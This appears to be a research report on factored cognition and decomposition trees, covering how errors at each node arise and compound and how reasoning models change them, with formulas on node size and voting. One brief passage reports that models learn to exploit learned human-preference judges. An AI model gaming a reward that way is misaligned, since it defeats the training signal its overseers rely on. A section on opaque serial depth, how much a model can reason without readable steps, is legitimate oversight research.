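# How reasoning models change the errors made at each node of a decomposition tree

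## Decomposition trees, their workers, and the reasoning done inside one node

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one *worker*, meaning a person in a single sitting or a language model (a program that continues a text piece by piece) in a single call. Somebody splits the question into subquestions, splits those again where they are still too big, and gives each one to a separate worker who sees little of the rest. Every question in the tree, including the top one, is a *node*, and the nodes that nobody splits further are *leaves*. Each worker above the leaves combines the answers from the nodes directly below, and the worker at the top writes the final answer, called the *root answer*.

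A worker in a decomposition tree may never learn what the top question was. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that hard intellectual work can still be done this way, by combining many small and mostly independent tasks. The research organisation Ought ran experiments on the idea from 2018, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions that you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, then supposes that you can also delegate up to 100 tasks during that time to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own time, but you get its reply at once. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the two rounds of delegation provide 10,101 sittings of 15 minutes. That is about 2,500 hours in total, more than most people work in a year. Nobody knows in advance which problems can be solved by that much work when it is split into separate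 15-minute sittings.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, were interested in decomposition trees for two reasons. The first was that a person can check a small piece of work more easily than a large one. Ought's later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, distinguishes supervising a system's reasoning steps from supervising only its result, and treats factoring as a prerequisite for supervising the steps. The second was that they hoped a tree would let them get more out of a worker who is limited but trusted. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, based a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. A person answers hard questions by giving subquestions to several copies of an AI model, the model learns to predict what this team would answer, and the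 improved model then replaces the copies for another round.

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The margin can be small; Christiano and colleagues would accept 10%. But a hand-written program split up the five toy problems in their experiments, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split real questions.

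A working tree on real material came three years later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A simple algorithm cut a novel into chunks, a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each chunk, and the model then summarised the summaries. Readers could often trace a fact in the final summary down the tree to the original passage. Without the tree, human training data would have cost over 50 times as much per item, because somebody would have had to read the whole book. The summaries still often left out important details or missed the wider context, and only about 5% matched human-written ones in quality.

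### A three-node tree

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about the largest risks in carrying it out. Suppose the document describes a new tram line. The root worker sees the question and the table of contents, and writes two subquestions. One worker gets the construction chapter and must say how many weeks of slack the timetable leaves before opening day. Another gets the budget chapter and must say what share of the cost depends on prices no supplier has agreed to.

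The construction worker finds that digging the tunnel takes 40 weeks. Laying track takes 20 weeks and cannot start until the digging ends, and test runs take 12 weeks and need finished track. Track-laying therefore ends in week 60 and test runs end in week 72. Opening day is 74 weeks after digging starts, which leaves two weeks of slack. The budget worker reports 5%. The root worker, who has read neither chapter, compares the two short answers and names the timetable as the largest risk.

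Several things can go wrong even in this example. If the construction worker overlooks the test runs, the slack comes out at 14 weeks, and the root worker may reason correctly from that number to a wrong root answer. If the root worker writes "delay" but means "slack", the construction worker may correctly answer the wrong question. This is a *hand-off error*, which arises between nodes rather than inside one. If the budget pays for one digging crew while the timetable assumes two, that is probably the worst problem in the document, but neither leaf worker can find it because finding it requires both chapters. The standing objection to factored cognition is that important questions tend to contain problems of this kind. Wu and colleagues met a mild form of the problem when workers on late chapters didn't know the plot so far, and worked around it by supplying summaries of the earlier parts.

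The construction node has a *reasoning depth* of three because its worker must do three steps in a row, each using the result of the one before (adding 40 and 20, adding 12, then subtracting the total from 74). Looking up the four figures doesn't add to the depth, since a worker could do that in any order. Reasoning depth is unrelated to the number of levels in the tree, which is what "depth" usually means for trees in computer science.

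How much reasoning a tree's designer should put into one node depends on the workers. Ought generally allowed people 90 seconds per node in its tree experiments, and ten minutes each in a relay where people took turns on one problem. With a language model, time matters less than whether the model writes anything down before it answers.

### Direct answers, prompted chains and reasoning models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs a round of arithmetic. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. In a *direct answer*, the model writes the answer, such as "two weeks", without any working before it.

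Prompting can get a large model to write out its reasoning steps without changing the model itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, and large models then wrote out steps of their own. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and beat a GPT-3 model that had been trained specifically for the task and used a separate checker.

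A *reasoning model*, by contrast, is trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems (9.3% in the table at the end of the post), and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The gap doesn't cleanly measure what writing out reasoning adds, because GPT-4o often writes out some working too. OpenAI did not disclose what it had rewarded, and it showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the chain itself.

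In January 2025 a Chinese company published a recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, and nobody scored the reasoning itself. The training then compared each attempt with its siblings:

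A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. If all 16 attempts have the correct layout but only one has the right answer, that one gets an A_i of nearly +4 and each of the others gets about −0.25. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and every A_i is zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right some of the time.

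The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as it began to check its work and start over, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, so the company added worked examples and further rounds of training to make R1.

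This training suits the tram timetable node, which has one right answer that a program could check, but not a node that asks "Which of these risks is the largest?" For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek-AI used learned judges of human preference, which it had kept out of the reasoning tasks because models find ways to exploit them. The root node may therefore not gain as much as the leaf. A right answer also earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad.

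### Why writing the steps down matters

If a ball is hidden under one of five cups and the cups are swapped many times, you can find the ball by following it through each swap. A model that answers directly has to work out the ball's final position in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this precise for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve whatever the length of the input. Following the ball through shuffles of any length lies outside that class, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Written steps change the picture, because each token that the model writes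 becomes input for the next pass through the layers. How much they change it depends on how many there are. For an input of length n:

- a number of steps that grows like log n adds little;
- a number proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, the cups included;
- a number that grows like some power of n takes in every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others.

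*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In its experiments, written steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations (the mathematical form of the cup game), especially in models with few layers.

One of the toy problems in Christiano and colleagues' early work on trees was to apply a permutation to an element up to 63 times. Their program split the problem in half, applying the permutation 2k times by applying it k times and then k times again, with a separate node for each half. A model that writes out its steps can do the same job inside one node, as a list of at most 63 lookups.

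The theorems concern idealised transformers and inputs that grow without bound, so they don't rule out a direct answer to a node of depth three, for which large models have dozens of layers available. They also establish only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and they don't give an error rate. Within those limits, the result is not in dispute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and report that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without.

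*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can run without passing through readable intermediate steps, and computes upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) develops a related measure and finds that, among openly available models, it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. By construction, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the Redwood measure. A model may learn to make better use of the layers it has, which the measure would miss. But the limit on how long it can reason without writing stays the same, so most of a reasoning model's new capacity has to lie in what it writes.

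### The error profile of a node

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to describe a worker in a tree. The *per-node error profile* has three parts: how often nodes fail (rate), which nodes fail (location), and whether a second attempt at the same node fails in the same way (repetition). Suppose two workers each get 5% of tram timetables wrong. One makes scattered addition slips, while the other overlooks the test runs whenever they appear in a footnote, which happens in 5% of documents. Slips can be remedied by *voting*, which means asking several times and keeping the most common answer. Voting doesn't help with the footnote error, because every attempt returns the same 14 weeks. All three parts of the profile affect how errors add up on the way to the root.

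Published scores give some evidence about whether models repeat their errors. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4% and o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. Voting removed about 5% of GPT-4o's failures and about 35% of o1's. It raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%, removing about 40% of its failures. The errors left in a reasoning model may be less likely to repeat, but these exams contain few problems. Voting also works only where the right answer is already the most common one. This was seldom true for GPT-4o, so its small gain doesn't show that it kept repeating one mistake. o1 probably repeated some errors too. Its score reached 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers, which suggests that on some problems it had found the right answer but a wrong one had outvoted it.

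OpenAI writes that o1 learned to break tricky steps into simpler ones. This is also decomposition, but it happens inside one node, without separate workers or hand-offs. One call to such a model could read both chapters of the tram document, do the timetable sum and perhaps notice the missing crew. This weakens the case for using a tree to extend what a limited worker can do. The case for using a tree to make answers easier to check is harder to judge, because "two weeks" may now rest on thousands of tokens of reasoning, and o1 users cannot read the original text of that reasoning. No published study seems to have compared people, direct-answer models and reasoning models on the same tree, so any account of what the tree is still useful for has to combine separate measurements with a fair amount of inference.

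## Trees worked by people and by early language models

Researchers studying decomposition trees commonly assumed that a person could think further inside one node than a language model could. They based this on a few small experiments. Ought tested people who worked in short turns or judged single steps of an argument, and other researchers tested how far GPT-3 could get with sums and factual questions. The experiments showed weaknesses in both people and models, but none tested the two on the same nodes.

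### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which volunteers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Ten minutes later, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the notes and the code. The relay on a puzzle ended when somebody computed the right answer.

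The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Ought estimated that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes to solve one. The result looks bad for short turns, although the players divided their time very unevenly. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, or at most 50 minutes of work, while one problem took 41 turns, or almost seven hours. Ought warned that it had not rigorously compared the relay with solo work, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay and might improve with practice.

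Players lost much of their time getting oriented. One later described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases this player needed the whole ten minutes just to read. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a small task that made sense by itself. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. Players also began to strike out dead ends and label their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

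A ten-minute node therefore contained less than ten minutes of reasoning, and the share left for reasoning shrank as the notes grew.

The 41-turn chain failed for a different reason. The players had to count the numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program recorded which digits each number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. That line was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thought it probably explained the failure. The program had become too large and complicated for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. A person working alone could easily have written the same line, but could have spent an hour looking for it.

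Each player in the relay could see the original puzzle and everything earlier players had left, so this wasn't a decomposition tree, where a worker sees one subquestion. The relay mainly tested whether people can do useful work in short sittings, which depended heavily on what the previous player handed over.

### Claim trees about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment with a structure closer to a tree. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated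 how likely the claim in that step was to be true.

Ought combined these judgments with a *weakest-link rule*, which counted the tree as true if the judges accepted every step and as false otherwise. This suits an overseer who worries most about accepting false claims, because a dishonest argument has to get past the judges at every step. However, a single mistaken rejection makes a true claim count as false.

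The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Ought compared three versions of each tree. Accuracy was 0.55 for the root claim alone, 0.65 for the root claim with quotes, and 0.69 for the full version with subclaims in between. Calling every root claim false would have scored about 0.51, because 25 of the 49 were false.

These accuracies somewhat overstate how well the method worked. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their judgments into one verdict by checking whether a chosen percentile of them exceeded a threshold. It fitted both the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each version of the tree. Judges who saw only the root claim had no other information, and when they had to pick true or false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The fitted settings still produced an accuracy of 0.55 from their answers. For the full trees,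 a different choice of percentile and threshold would have lowered accuracy from 0.69 to 0.55.

Ought didn't claim that the full trees did better than the version with quotes alone. Some judges of the full trees also saw more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Judges in the best full-tree setting were very cautious. They accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

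The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed. Given the same step and the same evidence, some were confident that the claim was true and others that it was false. They also tended to believe claims, with an average judgment above 50% for most steps, including most of those where the expert thought the claim false. Taking the average would have let more false claims through, so Ought used a low percentile to give the sceptics more weight.

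Ought looked for the causes of the method's errors under one simple setting, which accepted a step if the 25th percentile of its judgments was above 50%. Nine false claims passed. In eight of the nine trees, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, a step was too complex. Seven trees had both problems.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim linked the excitement to the political statement. The judges didn't notice the missing link. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and a quote can't show that an argument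 is missing a step.

For a false claim to pass under that setting, roughly three quarters of the judges had to lean towards accepting every step, so carelessness by one or two people doesn't explain the result. Asking more people doesn't help when most of them miss the same gap, so human nodes can produce repeated errors too.

Other errors began outside the node. In another tree, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long, while a rebuttal was limited to 200. A judge who reasoned perfectly from those quotes could still have got the answer wrong. Judges in the same setting also rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed substantially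 to eight of those rejections. The experiment's accuracy figures therefore reflect the judges, the tree builders and the rules for passing evidence, so they can't be read as an error rate for human nodes.

### GPT-3 on nested sums

The research group EleutherAI used arithmetic to test whether GPT-3 could do more when it worked in small steps. The first test used expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. Each extra level of nesting adds at least one operation that depends on the result of another, so reasoning depth grows with nesting.

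Each prompt gave GPT-3 ten examples before the problem. In one condition, the examples showed every intermediate step, and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps before answering. In another, the examples showed only problems and answers, and GPT-3 answered directly. In the third, GPT-3 also answered directly, but EleutherAI padded the problem with blank tokens to match the length of the worked version. This tested whether GPT-3 benefited from the steps themselves or just from the extra computation that a longer text brings.

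| Levels of nesting | Steps written out | Direct answer | Direct answer with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% |

Writing out the steps raised GPT-3's accuracy about fourfold at one level of nesting and more than tenfold at three. Padding didn't help, so the gain came from the content of the steps.

The written steps were unreliable, though. As the nesting went from one level to three, the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%, and the share of responses with a broken format, such as unbalanced brackets or a missing step, rose from 4.5% to 46%. EleutherAI concluded that the individual steps had become too hard for the model. The figures for wrong steps don't give a clean error rate per step. Some of those steps may only have carried an earlier mistake forward, since wrong steps and wrong final answers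 were about equally common at one level of nesting.

EleutherAI described this as factoring the problem, but every calculation happened in one call, without separate workers or hand-offs. In this report's terms, it compares a direct answer with a prompted chain inside a single node.

In a second test, which did use a tree, EleutherAI defined a function f, then a function g that used f twice, then a function h that used g twice, so the number of subquestions doubled at each level. Some calls to GPT-3 listed the values needed, and others combined them into an answer. The tree solved 22.0% of problems at one level, 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers.

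Those failures may be partly due to faulty prompts. The examples that EleutherAI printed for the combining step contain wrong values. One of them gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with 44, the correct value. A model that copied this pattern would learn to ignore the value passed up from the node below. The printed examples for the splitting step have a similar fault, since they include requests for values that the functions defined above them don't use. If GPT-3 was given the prompts as printed, its tree contained hand-off errors from the start, and a model with correct examples might have done better.

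EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on MathQA, a collection of five-option multiple-choice word problems. With or without worked solutions as examples, it scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Breaking a problem into smaller steps doesn't help a model that can't do any of them. A single step in these problems might require the model to infer that distance equals speed multiplied by time, and the worked solutions often left that out.

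### The compositionality gap

When GPT-3 fails on a nested sum, it may have got one operation wrong, or it may have been able to do each operation and failed to put them together. Press and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities for factual questions. They asked GPT-3 questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge that needed two facts in a row, and they also asked for each fact separately. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong as a whole among those whose parts it gets right:

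gap = (questions with every part right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every part right)

Suppose a model can say who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and when John Boyne was born (1971). If it can't say when the book's author was born, that question counts toward the gap. A model that gets both parts right for 80 books, but the full question right for only 60 of them, has a gap of 25%.

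Press and colleagues found that the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink as the model got larger. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that larger versions got better at single facts faster than at combining them. This was a good argument for trees, because if one worker names the author and another receives the name and finds the birth year, neither has to combine the facts. Press and colleagues also proposed self-ask, which does something similar inside a single chain. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it or passes it to a search engine, and continues until it can answer the original question. Self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of questions that require combining facts.

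The GPT-3 finding does not hold for all later models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap with short prompts that asked for the answer immediately. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap shrank with size, from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, though the improvement levelled off. The gap was also smaller in two reasoning models, each allowed up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, than in ordinary models of the same generation. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

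A gap of 31% is surprisingly large for a model that can generate the author's name before the birth year. The test may explain some of the gap, because Khandelwal and Pavlick counted only exact matches as correct, and a chain that ran out of tokens might never have reached an answer. They used 100 examples from each of four tasks, and they caution that the cause of the larger drop is hard to determine because OpenAI's models are proprietary and have other capabilities.

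The measure itself is also flawed, because a model that answers a question correctly once may have been lucky, and may not know the fact well enough to use it again. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across rewordings of the question. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual check failed this stricter one. Some of the errors that earlier studies blamed on combining facts probably came from not knowing the facts reliably.

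Even with the stricter check, models with similar knowledge failed at very different rates. Yu and colleagues tested small open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on historical dates. On questions that needed two facts, the failure rate was 0% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 12% for one tuned on human preferences, and 47% for one trained to imitate written reasoning. These rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model, and the three models didn't all share the same starting point. A more controlled test trained a single model by reinforcement learning on questions of this kind. Its failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while its knowledge of the facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. Letting models write out their reasoning reduced failures by a factor of three to five.

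In another test, Yu and colleagues put all the necessary facts into the prompt, using invented people and places so that the model couldn't rely on memory. In 36 of 165 cases the model answered every subquestion correctly, but in 32 of those 36 it still got the main question wrong. A worker near the top of a tree has a similar job, because it has to combine the answers from below that arrive in its prompt. A tree closes the compositionality gap when each node only has to look up one more fact about the previous answer, as with the author's birth year. When the last step is to rank or compare several answers, a direct-answer model at the root can fail even if every leaf is right.

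### Did people reason more deeply in each node?

People were probably better at arithmetic. An adult with ten minutes and a pencil would rarely get (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 wrong, while GPT-3 got such sums wrong about 85% of the time when it answered directly. But EleutherAI didn't test people on these sums, so this is an inference from everyday experience. The comparison is also uneven, because the person can write out steps and the model can't. EleutherAI compared direct answers to people doing long calculations without pen and paper. When GPT-3 could write out its steps, its accuracy on the easiest sums rose from 15% to 66%, so part of the apparent gap between people and early models came from whether they could write down their working.

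The book-summary trees of Wu and colleagues come closest to a task done by both people and early language models. People and a version of GPT-3 both summarised passages of about 600 tokens, with nearly the same instructions. A person took about six and a half minutes per passage, including the reading. The model's whole-book summaries were clearly worse on average than people's, but those people had spent over 12 hours reading the book and hadn't used a tree. The model's whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than its work at any single level of the tree, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. The difference in quality between whole-book summaries therefore doesn't measure how much better a person was at summarising one passage.

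The real workers were also not much like the ones in the theory. Ought's original thought experiment assumed equally capable and motivated copies of one person. The relay had volunteers who might spend their whole turn reading a stranger's notes, and the claim trees had judges who disagreed about the same few quotes. Some of these faults came from the set-up and might go away with practice, better instructions or longer turns. The failure to notice missing evidence looks harder to fix, since so many judges shared it.

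The human advantage probably depended on the node. It would have been large wherever the work took several dependent steps and the model had to answer at once. People may have had little or no advantage in judging whether three quotes support a claim, because that takes few sequential steps and the difficulty is in noticing what is missing. Testing this would have required giving people and models the same quotes, but in these experiments only people judged them.

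## How errors at the nodes become errors at the root

In the book-summary trees of Wu and colleagues, mistakes from every level reached the final text. How much such mistakes harm a root answer depends on how many nodes the answer relies on, how often each node fails, and whether asking again would help. A few simple formulas connect these quantities and show which properties of a worker matter most. Their assumptions are too strong for the percentages they give to serve as predictions for a real tree.

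### When every step must be right

Suppose a worker gets each step of a task right with the same probability p, however the earlier steps went, and one wrong step ruins the task. The probability of getting n steps right is then p^n. With 99% accuracy per step, a worker completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. Turning the formula around gives the number of steps that a worker completes with probability s:

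n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a worker can complete. A worker with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

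In a decomposition tree, n can count nodes instead of steps. If each of the three nodes in the tram tree succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed about 86% of the time. With 100 such nodes, all of them succeed 0.6% of the time. The formula uses the number of nodes that have to be right, regardless of how many levels the tree has.

This is too pessimistic for trees where some mistakes don't change the root's answer. If the construction worker reports three weeks of slack instead of two, the root worker will still name the timetable as the largest risk. Workers may also notice and fix their own mistakes. Failures that cluster in a few trees ruin fewer trees than the same number spread evenly, because a tree that has already failed can't fail again.

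The formula is too optimistic if accuracy falls during a task. Sinha and colleagues assumed constant accuracy only for the derivation, but in their experiments accuracy declined over a long task. This was partly because of *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that every token is equally risky. It separates k key tokens, which carry the long-range dependencies in a text, from the remaining n − k:

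P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 20 key tokens, each wrong 5% of the time, and the other tokens are never wrong. The answer is right about 36% of the time, almost the same as with a uniform error rate of 0.1%. If the answer grows to 2,000 tokens without any new key tokens, it is still right about 36% of the time, but with the uniform error rate it would be right only about 14% of the time. On this view, accuracy depends on the number of difficult decisions, which may be far smaller than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes.

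### The best size for a node

A tree's designer has to decide how many steps to put into each node. Smaller nodes require more hand-offs, each of which can go wrong, while larger nodes give the worker a longer context, in which accuracy may fall. The derivation below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

A task has N steps, split into nodes of d steps each, which makes N/d nodes. Each node has a hand-off error with probability h. In a very short node, the worker gets a step wrong with probability e. In a node of d steps, the average step error is e(1 + d/D), so D is the node length at which the average step error has doubled. When errors are rare and independent, the probability of having none is about exp(−x), where x is the expected number of errors. This gives

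root success ≈ exp(−N[h/d + e(1 + d/D)])

Node size affects only two terms, h/d and ed/D. As nodes get longer, h/d shrinks and ed/D grows, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

d = √(hD/e)

Take N = 1,000, h = 0.01 and e = 0.001. A worker whose accuracy drops off quickly might have D = 10, and one that can reason at length might have D = 1,000.

| Steps per node | Root success, D = 10 | Root success, D = 1,000 |
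|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 30% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 13% |

The best node size rises from 10 steps to 100. Replacing the workers but keeping ten-step nodes would give 13%, compared with 30% for 100-step nodes. A tree designed for early language models could therefore divide a task much too finely for reasoning models, even if it works better with them than it did before.

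Root success changes little near the best node size. With D = 1,000, nodes of 50 or 200 steps still give 29%. Node size also has a limited effect overall, because most of the expected errors don't depend on it. At the best size, the expected number of errors is N(e + 2√(he/D)), and with D = 1,000 the term Ne accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 expected errors. No node size can raise root success above 37% while e stays at 0.001. If D grew past 50,000, keeping all 1,000 steps in one node would give higher root success than any way of splitting them.

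Reasoning training could change e, D and h. A lower e and a higher D both favour larger nodes. But clearer subquestions lower h, which favours smaller nodes, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the best node size would increase or decrease.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, derive the same rule more carefully. Their best node size for a long task is √(2h/g), where g is the increase in step error with each further step. In the illustration above, g is 2e/D, so the two formulas agree. Anchan and Sen also prove that if step accuracy doesn't depend on context length, a single worker does at least as well as any split, however long the task is, because shortening the context then has no benefit. This result is separate from the argument that summaries lose information, a loss their model represents only through h.

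D depends on what reads the worker's answers as well as on the worker. Anchan and Sen gave the open model gpt-oss-20b the same arithmetic problems after increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Up to about 63,000 tokens, the share of wrong sums stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses without the required final answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Most of those responses still contained the right number, so in long contexts this worker gets much worse if another program has to read its answers but hardly changes if a person does.

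The square-root rule is still a prediction. Anchan and Sen found that splitting helped on a long bookkeeping task, but they didn't vary the node size to look for the best one. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied it on a small scale, using the task of working out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales. Each sale took five decisions, such as which country's rules apply and whether the customer has to account for the tax. Santos kept the model, tools and checks fixed and divided the five decisions among different numbers of workers. A single worker got 72% of cases right, five narrow workers got 77%, and both arrangements in between got 83%.

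That is the hump the formula predicts, and the errors also moved as expected. The single worker tended to go wrong early, when choosing the country, and the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the last decision, which combines all the others. But the lead over the five narrow workers was smaller than the margin Santos had set in advance, so the study doesn't confirm an optimum in the middle. When Santos inserted a false but correctly formatted record into the work, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most in the finely divided ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats the best subtask size as an open question and suggests that it may depend on model size.

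### What voting adds

Voting can raise root success above the limit set by e, which changing the node size can't do. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same subquestion repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes.

To see how well this works, suppose each attempt gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of attempts that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. Its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original, because the original contained k more right attempts than wrong ones. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so

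P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the right answer wins 99.9% of the time, after fewer than four attempts on average.

Voting with k = 3 raises root success for both node sizes in the tree with D = 1,000. One attempt at a 100-step node succeeds about 89% of the time, including hand-off errors, and the vote succeeds 99.8% of the time, so ten nodes give a root success of about 98%. One attempt at a ten-step node succeeds 98% of the time, and the vote almost always succeeds, so 100 nodes give 99.9%. The smaller nodes are therefore slightly better with voting, although the larger ones were clearly better without it, at 30% root success against 13%.

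These figures assume that a vote removes hand-off errors as easily as slips in reasoning. It does if the worker misread the subquestion, since another attempt may read it correctly. But if the root worker wrote "delay" and meant "slack", every attempt answers the wrong question. If all hand-off errors were of this kind, voting would remove none of them, and root success would be about 89% with 100-step nodes and 37% with ten-step nodes. The choice between fine and coarse splitting can therefore depend on where hand-off errors come from, which an overall error rate doesn't show.

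Meyerson and colleagues largely avoided this problem through their choice of task. Their model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, with a separate vote for each of about a million moves. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the complete position of the disks, so a hand-off could lose almost nothing. Anchan and Sen show that, however good the vote, the probability of completing L single-step nodes can't exceed exp(−(L − 1)h). A million-step task therefore needs a hand-off error h of around one in a million or less. A question about a tram line probably couldn't meet that standard, because no short message contains everything relevant from the construction chapter.

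The vote margin k needed to maintain a given success rate at the root grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each step is its own node and is 99.9% accurate, a million-step task succeeds about 37% of the time with k = 2 and 99.9% of the time with k = 3.

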